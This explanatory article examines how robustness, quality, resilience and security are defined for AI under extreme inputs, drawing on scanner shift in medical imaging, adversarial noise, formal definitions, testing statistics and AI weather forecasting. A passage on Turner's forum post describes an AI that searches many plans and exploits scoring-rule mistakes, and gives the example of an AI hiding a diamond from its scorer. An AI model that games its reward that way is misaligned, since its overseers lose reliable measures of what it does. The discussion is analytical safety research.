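# Robustness, quality, resilience and security as terms for AI safety under extreme inputs

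## What the dispute is about

In artificial intelligence, robustness means staying within a stated tolerance when stated conditions change. Researchers, standards bodies and lawmakers all ask for AI systems to be robust, especially under extreme inputs, which are very rare, far outside the intended range, or selected because they cause failure. But they often mean different things by the word, and some think quality, resilience or security would describe the aim better. Quality is the degree to which a system meets stated and implied needs under specified conditions. Resilience is the ability to limit a loss of function, recover from it and, on some definitions, adapt. Security is protection against deliberate attempts by people or systems to cause failure.

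Suppose a hospital uses a program that sorts medical images into healthy and diseased. The hospital buys a scanner from a different manufacturer, and the program starts giving wrong answers with high stated confidence. A quality engineer would call the program poorly made because nobody wrote down which scanners it had to handle. A machine-learning researcher would say it is not robust because its accuracy fell when the scanner changed. The person who runs the hospital's systems might accept the initial failure but ask why nobody noticed it, handed the images to human readers and restored the service. A security specialist would ask whether someone could cause the same failure on purpose. All four can be right, but they would have the hospital do different things, from writing requirements to controlling who may submit images.

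Something close to this happened in a research setting. *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes a system from DeepMind and Moorfields Eye Hospital that reads three-dimensional scans of the retina and recommends how urgently a patient needs treatment. The system gave the wrong recommendation for 5.5% of 997 patients scanned on the type of machine it had learned from, and for 46.6% of 116 patients scanned on another manufacturer's machine. The team then collected 152 scans from the new machine, labelled the tissue in some slices by hand, and retrained the part of the system that maps tissue. Errors fell to 4 in 116, or 3.4%.

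Five copies of the tissue-mapping network produced strongly different maps of the same unfamiliar scan, so this was not a clear case of confident error, and a designer could have used the disagreement as an alarm. Many medical classifiers give no such warning. *Few-shot out-of-distribution detection for automated screening in retinal OCT images* (2023) listed overconfident predictions outside the training domain among the reasons clinicians distrust them. The engineers restored the network's lost accuracy, which the program could not have done alone, so whether the system was resilient depends on whether the engineers count as part of it.

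### Models, data and unfamiliar inputs

The program in both examples is a trained model, which means nobody wrote its rules by hand. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers combine a statistical model of how inputs relate to outputs with a learning algorithm that changes the model as it receives more data. In a neural network, the algorithm adjusts a very large set of numbers called parameters. This process is called training, and the examples it uses are the training data.

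Developers hold some examples back from training as test data and check how often the model gets them right. Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019) explain in *Machine Learning Testing* that the performance that matters is on future data, which developers do not yet have, so they use test data in its place. Deployment is when the model starts working on inputs from real users.

Test results are a reliable guide to a model's performance only if the test data resembles the data the model will receive in use. If every test image came from one make of scanner, a high score is almost no evidence of how the model will perform on images from another make. A difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use is called a distribution shift. Some shifts do little harm. CSET notes that a network trained on black-and-white pictures of cats and dogs will probably manage similar pictures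 in colour, but it cannot identify a fish if its training data contained none. People sometimes misjudge which differences will affect a model's performance.

An adversarial input is one that somebody deliberately chooses to make a system fail. In the famous example from 2015, retold in Nature (2024), Ian Goodfellow and colleagues at Google added a little carefully calculated noise to a photograph that a network had correctly labelled a panda. The picture looked unchanged to humans, but the network now confidently labelled it a gibbon. A new scanner also changes images in ways the model has not encountered, but nobody chose those changes to make the model fail.

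Even an ordinary scanner change can make a classifier less accurate in two ways. A classifier usually produces a score, and its developers set a threshold above which the score counts as "diseased". The new scanner may change the order of the scores, so that healthy tissue ranks above diseased tissue. Or it may move the scores up or down without changing their order, which puts the old threshold in the wrong place.

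Gao, Kwon and Ramirez (2026), in *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification*, separated these two effects. They trained small networks to imitate large ones at spotting dividing cells in breast cancer tissue, each time testing them on images from a scanner left out of training. Imitation improved the small networks' ranking of cells. Yet when one small network imitated the strongest large model, its F1 score on yes-or-no decisions rose only from 0.711 to 0.725. F1 penalises both missed cases and false alarms, and has a maximum of 1. On one scanner the small network marked 21% of cells as dividing when the true share was 35%. Shifting all its scores by a single number, which the researchers estimated from the large model's answers on unlabelled images, raised F1 to 0.762. Without this correction, imitation would appear to improve robustness if measured by ranking,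 but hardly at all if measured by decisions.

*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) cites a comparison of identical slides on different scanners in which neither model size nor training scale reliably predicted robustness. Averages can also mislead. In *A systematic evaluation of grayscale conversion methods for mitigating color variation* (2026), a tissue classifier's F1 score fell when it was moved to a second scanner, from 0.71 to 0.39 for moderately abnormal tissue and from 0.44 to 0.14 for severely abnormal tissue.

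### From software engineering to AI safety

Software engineers used the word "robustness" long before most of this research existed. A glossary from IEEE (1990), the professional body for electrical and electronics engineers, defines it as the degree to which a system or component "can function correctly in the ...". Ladkin (2020), in *Robustness of software*, traced this definition forward to a 2017 international standard. He argued that because robustness comes in degrees, "is this system robust?" has no proper answer, and people should ask how robust it is.

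Ladkin also distinguished invalid inputs from mistaken ones. If a nurse enters a living patient's temperature as −30 °C, the entry is invalid. If the nurse types 36 when the thermometer read 38, the entry is valid but wrong, and the software cannot detect the error.

The unfamiliar scanner does not fit this scheme well. Its output is a proper image of a real patient, so it is valid input in the ordinary sense. It is invalid only if somebody has specified that the program accepts one make of scanner, and the quality engineer complained that this requirement was missing. In the older tradition, robustness and quality are not rival terms. Shahrokni and Feldt (2013), who reviewed research on software robustness, classed it as one of several attributes of quality.

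Machine-learning researchers kept the term "robustness" but applied it to different disturbances. Zhang and colleagues adapted the IEEE definition by measuring how much a system's correctness drops when something disturbs its data, its learning program or the underlying software framework. The panda image and later adversarial examples gave the term a narrower sense. In *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023), Izza and Marques-Silva wrote that robustness most often meant showing that no adversarial examples exist. *Implementing Responsible AI* (2023) gave both a "classical" definition, high accuracy under conditions absent from the training data, and a "more recent" one, resistance to attack. It also included tolerance of wrong labels in the training data.

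AI safety researchers, who study how AI systems might cause serious harm and how to prevent it, also use "robustness" as the name of a branch of their field. Krakovna, Ortega and colleagues (2017) built a set of small simulated worlds in which an agent collects reward while a hidden function scores how well it does what its designers want. They call it a robustness problem when the reward matches the hidden score and the agent still does badly, and a specification problem when the two differ, because the agent is then pursuing the wrong thing.

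A year later DeepMind's safety researchers extended the split. The opening post of their new blog, by Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini, divided the field into specification, robustness and assurance (Vika, 2018, *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*). Broadly, specification is about stating the right objective, robustness is about keeping the system working under disturbance, and assurance is about people's ability to monitor and control it in operation. The scanner failure falls mainly under robustness, because everyone agrees what the right diagnosis would have been. If nobody noticed the errors for a month, it also falls under assurance.

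The scheme did not settle the vocabulary even within DeepMind. Six months later, DeepMind (2019) listed robustness to small input changes as one of several specifications a system might have to meet. It used "specification" in the programmer's sense, a statement of what a system should do, so robustness became a type of specification, whereas the earlier scheme had treated the two as separate categories.

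Other safety writers broadened the idea of robustness or looked for an alternative to it. *AI Robustness*, a 2022 entry on the forum LessWrong, requires an agent to keep its goal as well as its capabilities when its data or environment changes. FAR AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) compares improving adversarial robustness with designing safety methods that tolerate vulnerable components. It favours the second because fewer people were working on it and progress on the first had been modest. This makes fault tolerance, which the IEEE glossary had listed as a related term, an alternative to improving robustness.

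### What the surveys found

Surveys of the literature confirm that "robustness" has no settled meaning. In *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare*, Balendran, Beji and colleagues (2025) examined 274 records and found eight concepts, including robustness to altered inputs, missing data, wrong labels, new populations or equipment, and deliberate attack. Altered inputs were the most common, at 27% of the cases they counted. They classed a change of scanner separately, as domain shift. Two papers could therefore each report a robust tumour classifier after running entirely different kinds of test. The review also links the concepts to different people. Patients mostly encounter disturbances during imaging, while developers see those that arise in training.

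In *A.I. Robustness* (2024), Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues summarised about 370 papers and concluded that robustness is ill-defined. Their own survey shows the problem. Its general definition of robustness is a model's insensitivity to errors in its parameters, but it then divides the field into robustness against adversarial changes and robustness against natural ones. Both mostly concern changes to the inputs, which the general definition leaves out.

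Loose usage does damage mainly because many papers do not define their terms. *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision* (2021) found that the research it covered largely lacked a mathematical definition of robustness. According to *A general framework for defining and optimizing robustness* (2020), the working definition is often only implicit in the experimental set-up or in the quantity that training minimises, and studies differ mainly in what their authors want the word to capture. More evidence will not resolve these differences. An editorial by An, Zhao and Du (2026), in *Robust machine learning*, still groups noisy data, distribution shift, novel inputs and adversarial inputs under robustness.

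*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) contrasts several definitions, including one from a technical report by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. The table compares that definition with three others, using the hospital's new scanner as the example for each.

| Source of the definition | What must hold steady | What changes | Result for the new scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
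| IEEE | Correct function | Invalid inputs or stressful conditions | Unclear, since the images are valid |
| ISO/IEC report, as summarised by Tamponi and colleagues | Level of performance | Any circumstances | Not robust, but no real system would pass |
| Common usage, according to Izza and Marques-Silva | A single prediction | Small changes to the input | No result unless the scanner's effect counts as small |
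| LessWrong | Goal and capabilities | Data or environment | Capability lost; a classifier has no obvious goal to keep |

Some of this disagreement is only about words. A computing dictionary defines *robustness* as the ability to recover from errors, which other writers call resilience. Zhang and colleagues describe both robustness and security as forms of resilience. People who argue from these definitions could settle their disagreement by agreeing on a vocabulary.

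Other differences would remain whatever terms people used. The 152 extra scans fixed the Moorfields system for one new machine, but that is no reason to expect it to withstand noise calculated to fool it. A hospital worried about both new machines and deliberate noise needs separate evidence for each. The choice between robustness, quality, resilience and security therefore depends on what exactly each term means, which failures it covers and what it leads people to measure.

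## Robustness as a relation between a system and its disturbances

The claim "this classifier is robust" is incomplete unless it specifies what stays stable, what changes, how widely it changes, and how much variation in the stable property is acceptable. *Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023) proposes a definition of robustness that requires all four.

### The definition

The robustness target is what has to stay stable. For a medical classifier this is usually accuracy, but it can also be a single prediction or the explanation that accompanies it. The robustness modifier is what changes, such as the make of scanner, the lighting or the mix of patients. The modifier has to come before the target in the steps from collecting data to using the model, because otherwise changing it could not affect the target.

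The domain of a robustness claim is the range of changes it covers. The tolerance is how much the target can change and still count as stable, so a larger tolerance makes robustness easier to achieve. Freiesleben and Grote would set a lower tolerance for a model that supports clinical decisions than for one that detects emails from fraudulent academic publishers.

A target is robust to a modifier if no change within the domain moves the target by more than the tolerance. In slightly simplified notation, Freiesleben and Grote write this as:

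for every m in D:  d(T, T | do(M = m)) ≤ α

T is the target and M is the modifier. The domain D is a set of values that M might take, and m is any value in D. The expression T | do(M = m) stands for the target after an intervention sets M to m. The function d measures the distance between two values of T, and α is the non-negative tolerance. If T is accuracy, d can be the difference in percentage points.

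The "do" comes from research on causality, where it distinguishes changing something from observing it. Suppose a hospital puts its new scanner in the emergency department, where patients are sicker and their images are harder to read. The hospital's records would show lower accuracy on the new scanner even if the scanner was not the cause. The expression do(M = m) refers instead to the accuracy the program would have if the same patients went through the new scanner. This is why Freiesleben and Grote call robustness a causal concept. A robustness claim is about what would happen if someone made the change, so it can be true even if nobody does.

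A trained model can be described as a mathematical function, whose output follows from its input without reference to causes. Freiesleben and Grote argue that causal analysis still applies, because models run on physical machines and the analysis works even for a pure function, though they admit it is more elaborate than necessary. That seems right for the panda picture, where the pixels alone determine the label. Causal analysis is more useful for the scanner, because scanners, patients and staff vary together in hospital records.

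Requiring the modifier to be a cause of the target also rules out trivial claims of robustness, in which no change in the modifier could ever affect the target. For example, a diagnosis program is trivially robust to the colour of the hospital's front door, because the colour has no effect on its diagnoses.

### Three scanners and a useless classifier

In an invented example, a classifier gives the right answer for 96% of images from a hospital's old scanner, and the hospital sets the tolerance at 3 percentage points. The domain is three new scanners, on which the classifier scores 95%, 94% and 92%, or 1, 2 and 4 points below the 96% baseline. The classifier is not robust over this domain because the 4-point drop exceeds the tolerance. Its average score on the new scanners is about 93.7%, only 2.3 points below the baseline, but robustness requires the score on every scanner to be within the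 tolerance.

The supplier can turn this failure into a pass in several ways. It can retrain the model until it scores 93% on the worst scanner, drop that scanner from the domain, which makes the unchanged classifier robust, or persuade the hospital to accept a tolerance of 4 points. It can even make the classifier worse on the old scanner. If the baseline fell to 94% and the three scores stayed the same, the distances would be 1, 0 and 2 points, and the classifier would pass.

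The formula has another odd consequence if d is the plain difference between two scores. A classifier whose accuracy rose from 96% to 100% on a new scanner would fail, because its score changed by 4 points. The hospital can avoid this by counting only losses beyond the tolerance as failures. This works for accuracy but is harder to apply to a single prediction, where no direction of change is obviously better.

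If the baseline drops further, to 55% on every scanner, all the distances are zero, so the classifier is perfectly robust over this domain even with a tolerance of zero. If there are only two possible diagnoses, it is also barely better than tossing a coin. Freiesleben and Grote reply that a model must first perform adequately under ordinary conditions, and that if it doesn't, "robustness is the least of its problems". They call adequate performance a necessary condition for robustness, but their formula doesn't include it, so anyone using the formula has to check the baseline separately.

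*A general framework for defining and optimizing robustness* treats robustness and accuracy as separate properties. It measures robustness by how likely a label is to stay the same when the input changes at random. One of its postulates is therefore that a classifier which gives every input the same label is always maximally robust. For example, a program that labels every patient healthy is right 55% of the time in a hospital where 55% of patients are healthy, and 40% of the time where 40% are. Its predictions are perfectly robust to the change of hospital, but its accuracy drops by 15 percentage points.

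In the same framework, a short proof shows that robust predictions preserve whatever accuracy a model already has. Suppose a model is right on a share a of ordinary inputs, and a disturbance changes the correct label for at most a share e of inputs and the model's answer for a share s. The model's accuracy on the disturbed inputs is then at least a − e − s, because a right answer can become wrong only if the correct label or the model's answer changes. If a new scanner changes nobody's true diagnosis, and changes a 96% accurate model's answer for 3% of images, the model is still at least 93% accurate. For the stuck classifier, the same calculation guarantees 55% accuracy.

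*Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning* also argues for distinguishing robustness from ordinary generalization. It criticises the common practice of measuring robustness by accuracy, as one would generalization, and proposes a separate measure.

### Generalization, extrapolation and uncertainty

Freiesleben and Grote considered replacing the term "robustness" with generalization, extrapolation or uncertainty, which statisticians already measure, and rejected all three.

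A model generalizes, in the usual sense, if it makes few errors on new data from the same distribution as its training data. The 96% in the example measures this. Nobody could have predicted the 92% from it, because it describes performance in an unchanging environment. Some researchers use "out-of-distribution generalization" for performance in new conditions, which is much closer to robustness. Freiesleben and Grote still prefer "robustness", partly because the other term doesn't specify which distributions count or how large a drop is acceptable. This is a weak reason, since anyone could specify both and keep the term.

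Their better reason is that robustness applies to more than performance. They cite research on software that highlights the parts of an image that mattered most for a prediction. Small amounts of noise in the image can produce very different highlighting. This would be a problem for a doctor who relied on the highlighting, and no measure of generalization would reveal it. *A Guide to Failure in Machine Learning* (Heim, Wright and Shriver, 2025) also treats robustness separately, and attributes failures to a lack of either reliability or robustness.

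Extrapolation means predicting for inputs outside the region that the training data covers. A model trained only on patients aged 20 to 60 extrapolates when it makes a prediction for an 80-year-old. Researchers disagree about where the region ends, but they assume that the relationship between inputs and correct answers stays the same outside it. Robustness also covers cases where that relationship changes, so extrapolation is at most one kind of robustness problem. In 2020, for example, a dry cough and a lost sense of smell were clear signs of COVID-19. By the end of 2022, the virus had mutated and these symptoms were less common among infected people. Patients with a cough were still within the region covered by a 2020 model's training data, but the cough had become weaker evidence of infection.

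Uncertainty estimates are harder to separate from robustness, because people also use them to work out how far a target might move when conditions vary. The main difference is that an uncertainty estimate weights each condition by its likelihood, whereas robustness treats every condition in the domain alike.

Suppose the classifier is 95% accurate on images from one scanner, 94% on images from the second, and 92% on images from the third. If these scanners produce 60%, 39% and 1% of the hospital's images, respectively, the expected accuracy is about 94.6%, which is 1.4 points below the baseline and may seem acceptable. If the third scanner instead produces 90% of the images and the other two produce 5% each, the expected accuracy is 92.25%, or 3.75 points below the baseline. The classifier fails the robustness test in both cases.

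Treating all conditions in the domain equally is useful when nobody has trustworthy probabilities, which Freiesleben and Grote think is often the case for future conditions of use. It is also useful when a single failure would be disastrous, because a likelihood-weighted estimate can look reassuring even if the worst case is terrible. But it also means that a system fails if a very rare condition takes its accuracy slightly past the tolerance, just as it would for a common one, and this gives suppliers a reason to leave rare conditions out of the domain.

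Freiesleben and Grote recommend robustness mainly for judging a model as a whole. They recommend uncertainty estimates for individual predictions, so that a doctor, for example, can give little weight to a highly uncertain answer.

Other formal definitions do not treat all cases alike. *A general framework for defining and optimizing robustness* assigns probabilities to inputs and disturbances, so robustness can be scored as average stability or by counting only the inputs whose label almost surely never changes. The boundary between robustness and uncertainty is therefore partly a choice of vocabulary. Whatever the terms, a hospital still has to decide whether it needs a guarantee for every scanner or a good average across them.

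### One concept or an umbrella

The review of healthcare research found eight concepts of robustness, so the word might cover unrelated things. Freiesleben and Grote reply that their definition fits the different uses. The table applies the definition to four problems they discuss, using invented domains and tolerances.

| Problem | Target | Modifier | Domain | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New equipment | Accuracy | Make of scanner | Three named scanners | 3 points |
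| Deliberate noise | One prediction | Pixel values | Changes too small for people to see | None |
| Loan applicants who adapt to the model | Accuracy | Applicants' behaviour | The first year of use | 2 points |
| Unstable explanations | Highlighted part of an image | Pixel values | Random noise up to a fixed strength | A tenth of the highlighted area |

The loan applicants are an unusual case because the model itself causes the disturbance. Once people know what raises their credit scores under a lender's model, some make small financial transactions just for that purpose. This shifts the data and makes the model's predictions worse.

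All four problems fit, so the uses of "robustness" do share a structure. But the structure is broad enough to fit a coffee machine, which is one of Freiesleben and Grote's own examples of something people call robust. Problems with the same structure can still have different causes and remedies. Freiesleben and Grote suggest varying the backgrounds of X-ray images during training to prepare a model for new X-ray machines. They also report that defences against deliberate noise tend to work only against certain attacks. Evidence for one row of the table therefore does not carry over to another, which is why Tamponi and colleagues want assessments under the EU's AI Act to state "robustness of what" and "robustness to what".

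### Local and global robustness

Many engineers and researchers apply the idea of robustness to one input at a time. A model is locally robust at an image x if it gives the same label to every image less than a distance δ from x. In Freiesleben and Grote's terms, the target is one prediction, the modifier is the image's pixels, the domain is every image closer than δ to x, and the tolerance is zero.

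Global robustness concerns the system as a whole, but definitions differ. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021), a white paper by engineers from companies including Airbus, Thales and Renault, uses the term for the combined effect of many changes, including changes to the model's design. *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI* (Hornischer, 2026) uses it for local robustness everywhere, meaning that whenever a model labels a realistic image, it gives the same label to all sufficiently similar images.

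Hornischer, who cites Freiesleben and Grote's account as a unified analysis, proved that this kind of global robustness is usually too strict a requirement. Suppose any realistic scan can be turned into any other through a series of changes smaller than δ, with every scan along the way also realistic. A globally robust classifier must give each scan in the series the same label as the one before it, so if the series runs from a healthy scan to a diseased one, both get the same label. The same argument applies to any two realistic scans, so the classifier must give them all the same label, which makes it useless.

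The proof does not apply if realistic images fall into separate clusters with a wide enough gap between them, because a classifier can then change its label in the gap without violating any robustness guarantee. But many tasks have borderline cases, which are common in medicine because diseases develop gradually.

A more general theorem in the same paper does without the assumption about gradual change. Hornischer starts from four principles that look reasonable:

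- If a model shows a behaviour robustly, it does show that behaviour.
- Trustworthy behaviour is robust.
- If a model does not show a trustworthy behaviour on every input, there is some input on which it robustly does not show it.
- If a behaviour is trustworthy, then it is also trustworthy that small changes cannot trick the model into that behaviour.

Together these principles imply that trustworthy behaviour never has a decision boundary, a place where the model shows the behaviour on one side and not on the other. Anyone who wants a useful notion of robustness has to give up one of the principles or accept that result.

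One solution is to let δ vary from input to input, so that it can shrink near a boundary. Hornischer thinks this makes robustness too easy to achieve. For example, a typical neural network might give each image a score and report a stop sign when the score exceeds 0.9. The score changes continuously with the image, so any image scoring above 0.9 can change by some amount before its score falls to 0.9. The network's stop-sign reports then count as robust however badly it was trained, even if that amount is too small for a computer to represent.

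He finds a probabilistic version more promising. It requires that most similar inputs get the same label, with closer inputs counting for more. This is stricter than allowing any δ at all, but it does not rule out the boundaries a useful classifier needs.

Pichler and Tagliaferri (2026), in *Robust Classification in ML*, do without a numerical distance. They pair classifications with regions in which the label should stay the same, and propose basing these regions on people's judgements about which cases are clear. A developer might require a system to always recognise clear stop signs, but accept mistakes on parking signs or in extremely poor weather. Borderline images can then have a label without that label being robust. But the developer still has to decide in advance which images matter, and drivers may most need the system to recognise signs in poor weather.

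### Inputs nobody foresaw

All of these definitions require someone to describe the domain. If the hospital buys a fourth scanner that uses a new imaging technique, a claim about the first three does not cover it. Freiesleben and Grote leave the choice of domain to the user, who should ask which changes might occur and which worst case needs a guarantee. They see little sense in a domain that includes everything, because every model performs worse under some conditions.

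Delseny and colleagues describe the same difficulty in aviation. The software standard DO-178C defines robustness much as the IEEE glossary does, as correct operation despite abnormal inputs and conditions, and engineers demonstrate it by testing against written requirements. But machine learning is attractive for tasks whose requirements nobody can fully write down, such as recognising pedestrians, so engineers cannot say exactly what would make a street scene abnormal. They can test with random disturbances, but people still choose the range of those disturbances, which only approximates what will happen on a real street.

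A group working on health AI at the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, has a similar criticism of the statistician Peter Huber's older definition of robustness as "insensitivity to small deviations from the assumptions". The group considers this too narrow for deep learning because developers often do not know which assumptions they can make.

The objection is partly mistaken, because a domain can be described without listing its members. "Every image within δ of this one" covers an enormous number of images that nobody has ever seen. "Every scanner this hospital will buy in the next ten years" is also a legitimate domain, even though nobody can name those scanners. Freiesleben and Grote's definition is about what would happen under a change, so it applies to those scanners too, although the hospital has no way to test them yet.

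Some learning theorists allow for a user who is unsure exactly which disturbances to guard against. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) calls this allowance "tolerance", in a different sense from the one above. It might help with noise slightly stronger than expected, but not with a kind of change that nobody considered. Assigning a probability to such changes does not solve the problem either. A hospital could assign a 5% chance to "something else", but it would still not know how accurate its classifier would be in that case.

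It may be more practical to have the system detect unfamiliar inputs and pass them to a person. This changes the target from "the right answer" to "the right answer or an alarm", which is easier to keep stable over a broad domain. But the alarm can also fail. Delseny and colleagues cite research on models built to estimate how typical an input is, some of which assigned high probability to data from outside their training distribution. A hospital that relies on such an alarm needs to know the domain in which it works.

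The definition can be defended against the objection about unforeseen inputs. A claim to withstand everything would be false of any useful system, and a stated domain at least lets the hospital see where the supplier's promise ends. But unforeseen inputs still limit how much safety a robustness claim can provide. If the domain is narrow, engineers can test it properly, but the system may fail on something new while the claim remains true. If the domain is broad enough to include the surprise, nobody can test all of it, and the claim is probably false. Safety under extreme inputs therefore depends heavily on which inputs people think to include, and the definition offers no method for finding them.

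## What makes an input extreme

Extreme inputs are the easiest to leave out when stating which inputs a robustness claim covers. An input can be extreme because it is rare, because it is far from the intended range, or because it was selected to cause failure. These properties often occur together, but each can occur without the other two.

An input can be extreme because it is rare, because it is outside the system's intended range, or because someone chose it to show the system failing, and any one of these can be true without the others. A Category 5 hurricane, the strongest kind, is rare, but people expect a global weather model to forecast hurricanes, so the storm is within the model's intended range, and nobody picked it to make the model fail. If a hospital replaces all its scanners with a make that the supplier of its diagnosis program had ruled out, every scan is outside the program's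 intended range, even though such scans are now the hospital's most common input. If a tester searches a year of routine scans and picks one that the program misread, the scan shows an ordinary patient on a supported machine and is extreme only because of why the tester chose it.

An input can also be extreme because it is unfamiliar to the model, which is different from being rare in the world. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Philip Koopman asks whether a child in a yellow raincoat and red boots, surrounded by reflected red lights, is an edge case for a robotaxi. Human drivers would just see a child. Whether the car's software does too depends partly on its training data, where developers can include many rare events or overlook common ones.

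How to interpret a failure rate depends on why the inputs are extreme. If rare inputs arrive by chance, a hospital can use a rate of one in a million to estimate roughly how often to expect failures. If someone is choosing the inputs, the hospital can learn very little from the rate, because that person can repeatedly submit the one input that causes a failure. If an input is outside the intended range, refusing to answer may be the best response, so testers have to decide whether to count a refusal as a success.

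### Inputs that only a search would find

A camera would almost never produce the noise in the panda picture by accident, but such inputs may matter even without an attacker.

The safety researcher Alex Turner addressed a similar question about AI motivation in a forum post, *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem*. He criticised a strategy in which developers write a scoring rule that captures what people want, then use it to train an AI to care only about scoring well. The rule would have to be right about every plan the AI might come up with, however bizarre. Turner thinks writing such a rule is extremely hard and unnecessary, because a scoring rule can shape an AI's motives in training without being safe for the AI to maximise.

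In the discussion under the post, one reader distinguished two extremes of unfamiliar input. Some inputs are missing from the training data but clearly implied by it, such as a series of videos that teaches knitting. Others have no coherent reason to occur in our universe, such as a sequence of lights and clicks that brainwashes people into enjoying kicking puppies. People would find those only by random sampling or deliberate search. The reader argued that a scoring rule must at least work on the first kind, because training keeps producing them. For example, an AI learning to make diamonds might put a diamond where the scoring system can't see it, get no reward, and learn the wrong lesson. Turner doubted that a more robust rule was the natural remedy. He added that scoring the situations that actually arise is a far smaller task than scoring every imaginable one.

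Inputs that a system is unlikely to meet by accident should still count as extreme when the system, its users or an attacker will be searching, because a search can find them. An AI that considers many plans and picks the one with the highest score is searching, and it will tend to find the scoring rule's mistakes. Suppose one plan in every million is worthless but gets the top score. A program that considers ten plans has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of coming across such a plan. A program that considers ten million has a 99.995% chance, and because it picks the highest score, it may well choose the worthless plan. A random test of a few thousand plans would probably miss the problem.

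An input found by search may still be one that could occur naturally. *Gray Swan Factory* (Hakim and Agrawal, 2026) started with Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. The study used a weather model to calculate how each small change in the starting conditions would affect the outcome, and adjusted those conditions step by step. The altered storm followed a track like that of Hurricane Sandy, which turned west and hit the US East Coast in 2012, but it was stronger, with a central pressure over 20 hectopascals (hPa) lower than Sandy's. The study found similar cases starting from four other hurricanes. It searched for destructive weather, not for forecast errors, and the storms are only as believable as the model that produced them.

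### What a clean test shows

For failures that arise by chance, the obvious approach is to run the system many times and count them. Suppose the system fails on a share p of inputs, and testers draw n inputs independently. The chance that they see no failures is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after a clean test:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 in 3/n comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the true failure rate were 3/n, n trials would produce no failures only about 5% of the time, and higher rates would make that even less likely. After 3,000 trials without a failure, testers can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about one in a thousand.

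To show that a system's failure rate is below one in a million, testers need about three million trials without a failure. A hospital that reads 100 scans a day would take 82 years to collect them. If one trial fails, testers need about 4.7 million in total. Even a failure rate of one in a million may be too high for a large service. At that rate, a service that handles a billion requests a day would fail about 1,000 times a day.

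The calculation assumes that trials are independent, that they have the same mix of inputs as real use, and that the system stays the same throughout. All three assumptions can fail. *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?* describes how hundreds of Waymo's robotaxis stalled and blocked traffic across San Francisco during a power cut in December 2025. Millions of normal trips would have provided almost no evidence about how the cars would handle a blackout, and the stalled cars were closer to one failure than to hundreds of independent ones. Koopman (2025) points out in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that every software update, perhaps every week, potentially invalidates earlier experience, as does every change in the cars' environment. A company that keeps improving its cars might never finish a three-million-trial test on a single version.

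### Why fixing failures may not help much

Most tests of complicated systems find failures, which engineers fix before testing again. How much this helps depends on how many kinds of failure there are. Koopman (2018) showed this with an imaginary self-driving car that meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles. If there are 100 types of surprise, each turning up once in 100 million miles, a billion miles of testing will show each type about ten times, and with luck engineers can fix them all. If there are 100,000 types, each turning up once in 100 billion miles, the same testing will reveal only about 1% of them. After engineers fixed those, the car would still meet a surprise every 1.01 million miles.

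The same thing happens with the inputs to any system. In the following example, two systems each fail on 1% of inputs, and engineers permanently fix each type of surprise as soon as they see it.

| | System with 10 surprise types | System with 100,000 surprise types |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of each type | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| Surprise rate before testing | 1% | 1% |
| Types seen in a million inputs | All 10 | About 9,500 |
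| Surprise rate after the fixes | Practically zero | About 0.9% |

In the system with 100,000 types, the chance that any one type stays hidden for a million inputs is (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 90.5%, so the remaining surprise rate is about 90.5% of the original 1%. Users would barely notice the roughly 9,500 repairs the engineers had made. Halving the original rate would take about 6.9 million inputs, and reducing it to one in a million would take about 92 million inputs and almost 100,000 repairs.

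This system has a heavy tail, which means that very rare cases together make up a substantial share of the total. The engineers could not tell this from the overall failure rate, which starts at 1% for both systems, but they would find out during testing. With ten types, they would on average have seen all of them after about 3,000 inputs, whereas with 100,000 types, new ones would keep appearing at almost the initial rate.

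The weakest assumption is that each repair fixes only one type. Giving a learned model extra training on children in raincoats may also improve how it handles children in fancy dress, which would shrink the tail much faster. Repairs can also break things that used to work. Koopman accepted in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that generalizing from road data to whole classes of unusual situations would help. He argued that a heavy tail could defeat a simple routine of driving, failing and fixing, and he put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution" when he applied it to real roads. How much the calculation applies to a learned model therefore depends on how well the model generalizes from the cases it has seen to rarer ones.

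### Weather forecasting as a test

Weather forecasting is a good place to check this, because there are decades of records and forecasts can soon be compared with the actual weather. AI weather models learn from past weather, whereas traditional models solve the equations of atmospheric motion.

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct experiment in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* From global weather data for 1979 to 2015, they removed every snapshot in which pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hPa. This removed roughly all tropical cyclones of Category 3 and above, and a quarter of the data. They trained the AI model FourCastNet on the rest. For comparison, they also trained it on the full data, and on data with a random quarter removed but the strong storms kept. Two more training sets lacked strong storms only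 in the North Atlantic or only in the western Pacific. They trained five models on each of the five training sets, 25 in all.

The models were tested on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. Those trained on strong storms forecast the strengthening fairly well, though they underestimated it. Those trained without strong storms forecast pressures that barely fell below 980 hPa, while the real storms fell below 970. If a forecast began when a storm was already strong, these models predicted that it would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, they forecast a moderate Category 3 storm and gave no sign that anything was wrong. Models trained with a quarter of the data removed at random did about as well as those trained on the full data, so the smaller amount of data was not the cause.

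All these models had similar accuracy on ordinary global weather, weaker cyclones and storm tracks, so checking only the usual averages would have missed the failure. But models whose training data lacked strong storms in just one ocean still had some skill at forecasting them there, apparently because they had learned from strong storms elsewhere. Strong storms outside the tropics did not help, even though their pressure was just as low, because different physical processes drive them.

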